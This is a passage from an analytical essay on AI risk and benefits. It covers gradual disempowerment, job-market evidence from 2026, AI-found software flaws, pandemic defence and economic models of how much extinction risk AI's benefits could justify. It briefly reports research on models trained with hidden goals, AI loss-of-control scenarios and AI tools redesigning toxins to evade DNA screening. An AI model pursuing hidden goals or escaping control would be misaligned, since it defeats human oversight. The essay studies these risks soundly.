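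Norway, which has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund, shares its oil wealth for a different reason. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Other political scientists doubt that oil harms democracy at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Michael Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the effect began in the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil from foreign companies.

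The best objection is that voters can demand a share of the money whether or not they work. Democracies already spend heavily on retired people, who pay much less tax than workers but vote in large numbers. Growth would also make such spending easier to afford. Paying every American $20,000 a year would cost about $6.8 trillion, or 23 per cent of an economy of $30 trillion. If AI made the economy four times as large, the same payments would cost less than 6 per cent of it.

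Drago and Laine reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that a country which taxed AI to pay its citizens could fall behind countries that did not. They also expect surveillance and armed drones to make revolt hopeless, so people in a future Oman would have no way to threaten their ruler. This is a serious worry for people living under dictators. For established democracies, Drago and Laine have to show that people who are no longer needed as workers would also lose the power of their votes, and a change in the source of tax revenue is not enough to show this.

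### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives reasons to think that votes would lose their power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so businesses mostly make what people want. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Harmful ideologies have also been limited, because beliefs that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them.

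AI could remove this dependence through many small decisions that each look sensible. For example, a company that insists on human approval for every purchase loses business to one that lets AI decide. Politicians ask AI systems to draft laws because the drafts are good, and after a while few people understand the laws well enough to object. A government replaces police officers with machines that never disobey. Elections continue but have less and less influence on what the government does. All of this could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. In the intelligence curse, by contrast, powerful people knowingly stop investing in everyone else.

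Kulveit and colleagues do not expect people who lose influence over one system, such as the economy, to be able to recover it through another, such as the state. Suppose AI replaces most workers and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People would depend on the state for money, but the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

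They describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, people stay rich in absolute terms through investments or public payments, but have less and less say over what the economy is for. People would still receive AI's medicines, so the harm would be a loss of self-government. In the extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so food and housing become unaffordable, even though entertainment and some new drugs may be plentiful. Only the extreme outcome would prevent most of AI's benefits from reaching people.

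The crucial claim is that formal powers, such as votes and property, would not last long once nobody needed people's labour. A good deal of evidence counts against it. Heirs and pensioners have kept their property for generations without working, and shareholders control companies they have never worked for. AI could even strengthen people's formal powers, for example by explaining a bill to a voter or preparing a lawsuit for someone who cannot afford a lawyer.

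But human judges and police officers protected those heirs, and human taxpayers paid their salaries. Kulveit and colleagues identify a real danger, but no society has ever run without human labour, so neither they nor their critics have a precedent for estimating how likely property and votes are to survive without it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises accounts of how that society would come about for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. Yet falling wages would leave consumers with less to spend on the products of companies that use AI. Angry voters could also block data centres or restrict AI while their votes still counted. AI companies would have to keep raising money despite this for disempowerment to continue. Drago and Laine think they could, because companies and governments can trade with each other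 even when consumers have little to spend.

### Evidence from the job market in 2026

Both arguments begin with AI replacing workers, which economists can try to measure. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could do, then followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

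The researchers found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at the companies in their sample rose by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed group of occupations rose by about 4 per cent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers they started with, the exposed occupations ended with 89 and the others with 110, a gap of 19 per cent. The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025.

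This gap arose mostly because companies hired fewer young people, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers. The falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people use it to help with their own work.

In March 2026, Harris told The Great Simplification that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found a 16 per cent job loss that they could attribute to AI "with high confidence". The figure comes from an earlier version of the study and is a relative decline in employment for young workers in AI-exposed occupations. The researchers say their data do not establish its cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before ChatGPT. But the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers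 exclude technology companies.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found a similar pattern among new graduates. Initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent for those whose degrees were most exposed to AI. The paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. This can happen even if the pay for each job stays the same, so the result is compatible with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that base pay changed little.

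The largest estimate of missing jobs came in November from two American research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. They found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace, a shortfall of about 4.5 per cent (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

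The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The researchers name higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic as other possible causes. The fall of 700,000 is a plain count, but it does not separate the effect of AI from the effects of those other causes either.

Output in these parts of the economy has kept growing. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that a group of white-collar industries produces more than 40 per cent of US economic output and that its employment has fallen by 1.9 per cent since November 2022. Drago and Laine would expect output to rise with fewer workers, but the same thing happened in American manufacturing for decades without ending the country's need for workers.

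*Generative AI*, a Banque de France study published in October by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had also fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at companies that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other companies.

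Taken together, the studies make it plausible that AI is eliminating some entry-level jobs. Drago and Laine predicted in April 2025 that cuts would start there and then move up to senior staff, but the American data show no sign of that upward movement so far. None of the studies shows mass unemployment caused by AI, a collapse in taxes on wages, or any loss of political power. They cannot rule out these outcomes in the future, because both arguments concern AI that can do nearly all work, and companies were not yet using AI that way when the researchers collected their data.

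### Who gains when a few firms sell labour

Innovators have usually kept little of the value they create. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States had captured about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He compared productivity growth with profits above the normal return on investment. Those extra profits were small because rivals copied new products and methods, and the resulting competition lowered prices, so consumers received most of the gain.

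AI has followed this pattern so far. Stanford University's AI Index reported that the price of using a model as capable as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that nearly half of American workers use AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also hopes for wide use at low prices when he argues for broad public access.

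However, cheap AI does not automatically make other things cheap. Banque de France's *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* reports that more than two-thirds of French companies with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026. They expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderate loss of jobs, but no significant cut in their prices. Competition may force prices down anyway, as it did in Nordhaus's data.

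Harris expects employers to end up paying five or six AI companies for work that people do now. How much those companies could charge would depend on competition. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. If the employee costs $50,000, a company with no rivals could charge $45,000 for the system and still find buyers. With several rivals, the price would fall towards the cost of running it, and customers would eventually get most of the $40,000 saving.

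Five or six companies can compete fiercely, but they can also settle into charging similar high prices. Models that anyone may download and run would limit those prices, much as Cipla's copies limited the price of HIV drugs. Even then, the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as land, electricity or computer chips, could raise their prices and take much of the gain.

Lower prices also do little for people who have lost their income. Suppose AI makes half of what a household buys 80 per cent cheaper, so its usual shopping costs 60 per cent of what it did. A household that still earns $50,000 can now buy what used to cost about $83,000, but one that has lost those wages and lives on $10,000 of public support can buy only what used to cost about $17,000. The second household is much poorer than before, even though perfect competition has left inventors with almost none of the gains.

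Nordhaus's estimate is good evidence that AI companies will not keep most of the value they create as long as they have real competitors. But he studied a period in which most households lived on wages and workers' share of national income stayed fairly steady, so his estimate is not evidence that people without wages would share in that value.

Those people would need some other income, such as a share in the profits of AI. Alaska has done something similar with oil. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a public fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when oil prices fell and the state ran short of money, the governor cut the payment by about half. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore it in full, but legislators have continued to pay less than the old formula would give.

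## Whether AI's benefits protect against its harms

Premise 3, that AI's benefits do not prevent its harms, is the easiest of the three to attack. Harris is right that a cancer drug cannot restrain an AI that has escaped human control, but other benefits, such as repaired software, can reduce the danger.

AI's benefits fall into three groups, according to how they affect the gravest risks.

| Effect on the risk | Examples |
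|---|---|
| None | Cancer drugs, breast screening, better delivery routes |
| The benefit lowers it | Repaired software, early detection of new diseases, vaccines, methods for keeping AI under control |
| The capability behind the benefit raises it | Finding software flaws, designing proteins and viruses, speeding up AI research |

A benefit of AI can lower a risk even though the capability behind that benefit raises the same risk. For example, finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing it and exploiting it.

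A finished cancer drug has no effect on the risk of catastrophe, but the software used to design it might. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed their drug-design software to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX.

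### Finding and repairing software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public because nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported a month later that these organisations had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

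Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and is often maintained by volunteers. According to Anthropic's public count, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in such software by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and fixed 629 flaws, or roughly 90 a month since April. At that pace they would need about four more years to deal with the remaining reports, though some will be false alarms.

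Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes a less favourable count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic's itemised ledger covers about a fifth of the findings, and Garrity found only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries but marked only 15 as fixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received. He found that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as minor ones.

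Anthropic says there are too few people to check reports and write repairs, and that some maintainers have asked it to slow down. Companies that repair their own code don't have to wait for volunteers. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model that is less capable than Mythos Preview.

AI can write repairs too, but people still have to check them. Half of the AI-written repairs in one study didn't work, according to *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), an interview with a co-author of the study. Other companies are trying to reduce the maintainers' workload. In June, OpenAI started Patch the Planet, a programme for open-source projects (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, staff reduced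 thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

Defenders win if repairs reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws. Suppose defenders get a model six months before attackers get an equally good one. If defenders take a month to find and check a flaw, two weeks to repair it and three months to get users to install the repair, they finish with six weeks to spare. If their report of the flaw first waits a year in a volunteer's queue, attackers have more than ten months to use the flaw. A public repair can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, which leaves users less time to update.

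The defenders' lead is probably short. In May, Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models soon, and by December two OpenAI models had taken over AISI's hardest test network. Those models have safeguards, which gives defenders some extra time.

Defenders have a better chance over a longer period, because attackers can't use a flaw once everyone has repaired it, and AI can catch new flaws before companies release their software. But AI also helps companies write far more software, which contains new flaws, and many hospitals and factories run old equipment that nobody updates. The 2026 evidence suggests that AI already protects organisations that can repair their own code quickly. Organisations that depend on overworked volunteers for repairs may be attacked before the flaws are fixed.

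### Detecting diseases and making vaccines

AI may do less for vaccines than people expect. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised it that December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months, because the rest of the time went on testing, manufacturing and review.

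The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that could be too slow for a disease whose cases double every three days. There are 33 doublings in 100 days, which would turn one case into 8.6 billion if growth never slowed. A real epidemic would slow well before then as it ran out of people to infect, but the vaccine would still come too late for most people unless something else slowed the disease first.

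Early detection would help because, at the same doubling time, an outbreak discovered a week earlier has about a fifth as many cases. Researchers in Houston found measles virus in sewage collected on 7 January 2025, ten days before health officials confirmed two cases in the same area. They used a genetic test that screens for thousands of viruses at once. AI could improve such systems by picking out sequences that match no known virus, though the Houston result did not depend on AI.

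Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines how defences against a pandemic could work in 2042. Within a day of scientists identifying a new virus, people's pocket air testers can detect it in a single breath. Most buildings already filter their air, and within weeks any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from public instructions. The outbreak ends in two months because 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. In the standard model of epidemics, if each infected person would infect *R* others, an epidemic shrinks once precautions prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of infections, which is a third if *R* is 1.5 and two-thirds if it is 3. Buterin's story describes what a good defence would require, and most of it does not yet exist.

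AI can also weaken existing defences. Companies that sell custom DNA use software to check orders for dangerous genes. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could redesign toxins and other harmful proteins so that this software missed many of them. The team designed the proteins on computers but never made them. They warned the software's makers before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Defenders did well here because they found the weakness first and only a few suppliers had to install the update.

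AI's protective benefits depend on several conditions, including public trust. Stopping a pandemic requires detection systems, filters and factories that are in place before it begins. Somebody also has to pay for them, and people have to accept the results. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth about $500 million.

### Using AI to make AI safer

The most relevant benefit for preventing a loss of control would be AI that helps people understand, test and correct other AI systems. In July 2025 Anthropic described AI agents that examine models for hidden faults. Researchers had trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and a single agent identified that goal in 13 per cent of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. Models have become much stronger since then, and safety research involves a lot of programming,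 which they do well.

However, finding a planted fault does not show how much safer real systems become. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe. In Gan's illustrative scenario, an AI company's final model would be 57 times as dangerous per month as a regulator allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If the company uses all of its computing power for this research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes about 17 months, or 34 if the research is half as productive. The scenario relies on judgments by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so the figures mainly show how much the time needed depends on the unknown productivity of safety research.

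AI also speeds up the work that makes models more capable. Suppose that without AI, people would need four years to build a dangerous system and six to learn how to control it. If AI makes both kinds of work four times as fast, the system arrives after one year and the method of control six months later, which is still too late. The method would arrive in time only if AI helped safety research more than other AI research, or if companies moved staff and computing power to safety.

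People must also be able to check the results. A programmer can test a software repair by trying the old attack again. It is much harder to test a claim that a model will behave well in situations nobody can safely create, especially if the claim comes from an AI that may have the same fault as the model. AI can protect against a loss of control only if it produces methods that people can verify, and does so before anyone builds the systems that need them.

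### Whether growth makes people safer

Growth might also protect people indirectly. Rich societies tend to spend more on safety, so if AI makes people richer, they may pay for much stronger protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, worked out when this spending would make faster progress safer.

They begin with the danger of living with a given level of technology. Each level has a hazard rate, the probability per year of an existential catastrophe. If *X* is the sum of the hazard over all future years, the probability that humanity survives is e^(−*X*). Suppose the world must get through a period in which the hazard rate is 1 per cent a year. If the period lasts 50 years, *X* is 0.5 and the probability of surviving it is 61 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the probability is 78 per cent. Faster progress may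 bring the most dangerous years forward, but it also reduces their number. If progress stops while the hazard is still 1 per cent a year, a catastrophe is certain eventually.

This is a reason for speed only if a safer period lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain how growing wealth might bring one. In a second model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety as technology makes life richer and more dangerous. At first people are poor enough that the planner gives up nothing, and the hazard rises. Once people are richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner spends heavily on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

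In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if two assumptions hold. First, the risk-aversion coefficient γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer, has to be above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a common estimate. Second, safety spending has to be effective enough that the hazard would keep falling if people held their consumption constant and put all further growth into safety.

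In their worked example, the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks in about 25 years. It eventually falls by 0.4 per cent a year, a pace at which it takes about 170 years to halve. Humanity has a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. An additional risk of catastrophe of about 1.1 per cent would cancel this gain, so if AI delivered ten years of progress at once but added a 2 per cent risk, humanity would be worse off.

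Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe several cases in which their result fails, including when the danger comes from introducing new technologies rather than from living with existing ones. If each new system carries the same risk however quickly people build it, as in models by the economist Charles Jones, speed doesn't change the total risk. If rushing makes each system more dangerous, speed can increase it. In the 50-year example, if going twice as fast quadrupled the hazard rate to 4 per cent a year, the probability of getting through would fall from 61 to 37 per cent. AI could well be such a case if, as Harris fears, companies in a race skip safety work.

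Progress also has to speed up in every area. If AI accelerates dangerous technologies while laws, inspectors and protective tools improve at their old pace, the total risk can rise. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, this lowers the probability of survival to zero. The benefit from wealth depends on governments spending roughly what they should on safety, and Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that they spend far less.

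Rivalry is another reason to doubt that wealth brings safety. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that countries, however rich, may spend on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. The Cold War supports this objection, since the United States and the Soviet Union were both much richer in 1985 than in 1950 and had far more nuclear weapons.

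At least one objection to the early draft no longer applies. According to a *Summary* of his criticism, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the draft tied risk to consumption, even though technology plausibly causes the worst dangers. In the 2024 version, risk depends directly on technology.

A revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may be high, though not necessarily unlimited. A passage quoted in *Strategy* (2PM, 2026), a business blog post, explains that growth can be too fast as well as too slow if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. A general model cannot show whether AI's present pace is above or below the safest rate.

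Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote that their argument does not count against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. Some readers have drawn a stronger conclusion. Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay on the 2024 version of their paper, ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be "the biggest risk of all".

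### Superintelligence as protection against other dangers

A superintelligence that people could control might prevent nuclear war, stop pandemics and deflect asteroids. This would be a reason to build it soon if the world is in great danger without it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the risk from AI with these other risks, using estimates from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord.

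Ord estimates that nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, and that natural causes have a much smaller chance. Together these risks come to about 0.003 per cent a year. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this chance by about 1 percentage point. On these figures, delaying superintelligence by a year removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

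The comparison is closer for dangers from new technologies. From Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangers that people might create, McAleese calculated a combined risk of about 8 per cent this century, against 10 per cent for AI. He considers this the best argument for building superintelligence sooner, because it could help people deal with the other technologies safely. However, 8 per cent spread evenly over a century is about 0.08 percentage points a year, roughly a twelfth of the risk he expects a year of safety research to remove. By his figures, waiting a year is still safer, unless most of the other dangers arrive soon or safety research achieves less than a tenth of what he guessed. His guess about safety research is the weakest part of the comparison, because it assumes that the problem takes about 50 years to solve and that progress is steady.

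The order of events matters more for premise 3. A superintelligence would provide this protection only if people could control it, so they would first have to avoid losing control of it. It could remove other dangers, which might make building it worth the risk, but it could not protect people from the danger of creating it.

### Choosing the protective benefits first

People could try to develop the protective benefits before the dangerous capabilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this differential technological development. McAleese quotes a definition of it as slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that lower it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that even several years of this could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform the world, and that it need not slow science as a whole. Researchers would put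 some of their effort into goals other than speeding up science.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants people to speed up the development of technologies that protect against physical attacks, disease, hacking and misinformation, without giving more power to a central authority. The idea has some support among investors. 80,000 Hours reported that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First had launched a programme for companies developing such technologies, and that its co-founder Matt Clifford called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world.

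The objection that Buterin found most compelling is that superintelligence may be only a few years away, too soon for people to build good defences unless they also slow the dangerous work. He suggested making people legally liable for the harm AI does, possibly including the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over. This would give a hospital or factory a strong reason to install software fixes. If liability was not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

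Speeding up only the protective uses of AI is also hard when the same capability can be used for protection and harm. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software used by billions of devices, and then built an attack that would let criminals run a convincing copy of a bank's website. Safety research can have the same problem. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop a way to train models on people's judgments of the models' answers. The method made models better at following instructions, but it also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which intensified the race to build stronger models.

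People can still separate defence from attack later. An air filter or a repaired program doesn't help an attacker, even if the AI that made it could also have designed a weapon. A company can also decide who gets a capability first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But this let one company choose about 50 organisations for early protection, the kind of central control Buterin wants to avoid. Releasing the model to everyone at once would have helped more defenders, but attackers would have got it too.

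Premise 3 is too strong as Harris states it, because some of AI's benefits can prevent some of its harms. It would be correct to say instead that most of AI's benefits do nothing to prevent its worst harms, and that the protective ones prevent a harm only if people have them in place before it occurs.

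## How much risk of extinction the benefits could justify

Even with good defences, building advanced AI might carry some risk of killing everyone. People accept small risks of death for large benefits, for example when they have surgery, so a risk of extinction does not automatically rule AI out. Economists have estimated how large a risk its benefits could justify, and their answers range from less than one in 10,000 to more than nine in ten. Most of the variation comes from how much they think extra wealth is worth to people who are already fairly rich, and from whether they expect AI to make people live longer.

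### The break-even risk

Let *W* be the value of the world without advanced AI, including its future, and let *B* be the value that AI would add. If AI kills everyone with probability *p*, going ahead gives people *W* + *B* with probability 1 − *p* and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth taking only if (1 − *p*)(*W* + *B*) is greater than *W*, so the break-even risk is *B*/(*W* + *B*).

Suppose *W* is 1,000 and *B* is 100. The break-even risk is 100/1,100, or 9.1 per cent. A 10 per cent risk is too high, because 90 per cent of 1,100 is 990, which is less than the 1,000 people have without AI.

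A danger that would destroy neither the world nor AI's benefits matters far less at the same probability. A 10 per cent chance of a separate loss of 50, say from an expensive accident, is an expected loss of only 5. Going ahead is then worth 1,095, so people keep nearly all of the gain.

With a 10 per cent risk of extinction, the expected loss is 110, of which 100 comes from losing the present world and 10 from the cancelled benefits. The asymmetry argument concerns the cancelled benefits, but unless *B* is very large, the stronger reason for caution is that people would lose what they already have.

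Larger benefits justify larger risks. If *B* is 1,000, the break-even risk is 50 per cent, and if *B* is 9,000, it is 90 per cent. If *B* could grow without limit, people should accept almost any risk short of certain extinction. But if *B* could never exceed 200, no risk above 16.7 per cent would be worth taking. Such a ceiling would also remove the problem with Harris's "positive infinity of benefit", because people could compare a finite benefit with the risk.

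### What extra wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones of Stanford University used standard economic assumptions to estimate the benefit. American government agencies value the life of an average person at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times what the average American consumes in a year.

Jones combines this figure with the risk-aversion coefficient γ, which is higher if extra wealth loses value faster. Set today's average consumption, *c*, to 1 and the value of being dead to 0. A year of life today is then worth 6, and the formulas for a richer life are simple:

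- If γ is 1, a year is worth 6 + ln *c*. Each doubling of consumption adds about 0.7, however rich people already are, so there is no ceiling. Economists call this log utility.
- If γ is 2, a year is worth 7 − 1/*c*. Doubling consumption raises the value to 6.5 and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, but no amount of wealth can raise it above 7.

If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a person's life. With γ at 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that unlimited wealth could provide. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, and nobody would have grown richer without it, the break-even risk of extinction would be only one in seven.

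### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's first model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year. To simplify the calculation, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that there is no growth without AI.

Running the AI for one more year adds growth *g* to consumption. It also brings a probability δ of losing lives whose value, measured in years of consumption, is *v*(*c*). People should continue as long as δ × *v*(*c*) is less than *g*, and stop when

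*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ.

If AI brings 10 per cent annual growth and a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, people should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. A year of life is worth six years of consumption at the start, and this ratio rises as people get richer, because their lives improve and an extra dollar adds less to them. How soon it reaches ten depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises.

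| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, *v*(*c*) is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, a 55-fold rise in consumption. That is three times the growth in American income per person since 1870, and people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to get it. With γ at 2, *v*(*c*) is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

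If the hazard is 2 per cent a year, *g*/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should not switch the AI on at all, even with log utility. The model is therefore extremely sensitive to the hazard rate, which nobody knows. Jones calls the two rates he uses "completely made up".

The model also predicts that rich and poor people will disagree about how much risk to accept. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would accept a hazard of up to 4 per cent a year for 10 per cent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years and would refuse anything above 0.8 per cent. A poor person can therefore reasonably want an AI that a rich person would reject, provided the growth reaches the poor person.

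### Why longer lives change the answer

In his second model, Jones considers whether to adopt AI permanently if doing so carries a single risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. He also gives less weight to later welfare. When births, deaths and this discounting are combined, each year counts for 2 per cent less than the year before.

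With γ at 2, each year would be worth 7 if people were infinitely rich from the start, and the whole future would be worth 7/0.02, or 350. Because their wealth is finite, we subtract 1/(0.02 + *g*), where *g* is the growth rate. Without AI, *g* is 0.02, so we subtract 25 and the future is worth 325. With AI and 10 per cent growth, we subtract 8.3 and the future is worth 341.7. AI therefore adds 16.7, and the break-even risk is 16.7/341.7, or 4.9 per cent.

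Infinite wealth would raise the value of the future only from 341.7 to 350, and the break-even risk to 7.1 per cent. If AI keeps growth at 10 per cent and also halves the death rate, the weight of later years falls by 1.5 per cent a year instead of 2, the future is worth 458, and the break-even risk rises to 29 per cent. The rise is larger because longer lives add years, whereas wealth can only improve each year up to the ceiling. Jones describes lower mortality and existential risk as "in the same units", since both are about whether people are alive.

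| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner used a γ of 1.5 in their work on growth and safety. At that value, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of about 10 per cent if AI only speeds up growth, and 34 per cent if it also halves mortality.

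Halving mortality is a much bigger benefit in the model than in real life. Jones assumes that people of every age are equally likely to die in a given year, so halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In reality, an adult's risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. If medicine halved that risk at every age, an 80-year-old would have about the same risk as a 72-year-old has today, and life expectancy would rise by only about eight years. With eight extra years instead of a hundred, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of about 8.5 per cent when γ is 2.

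Curing a single disease would do even less. Demographers have estimated that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because people saved from cancer eventually die of something else. A risk of one in four is therefore acceptable in this model only if AI greatly slows ageing, a far more ambitious goal than the cures Harris uses as examples.

In the model, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk only if AI does not lengthen lives. When Jones discounts the future much less, the break-even risk for infinite wealth falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with γ at 2, because a longer future is at stake and people would eventually have become rich without AI. If AI also halves mortality, the break-even risk rises to 91 per cent, partly because the model holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for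 ever.

Jones also describes a simpler case without this effect, in which the same number of people are born each year but each lives twice as long. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept a 50 per cent risk of extinction for this, since total welfare would double.

### A much stricter result

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, first circulated their own calculation in January 2025. The current version is titled *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), where "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. It considers AI that does all economically valuable work better than people. Growiec and Prettner argue that growth would explode only if this AI also took over the main decisions in business and government, because human decision-making would otherwise slow it. If so, people could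 not get the largest benefits without exposing themselves to the danger.

In their preferred case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 per cent, and growth rises from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is then 0.28 per cent. With log utility it is 45 per cent, and with γ at 2 it is about 0.001 per cent.

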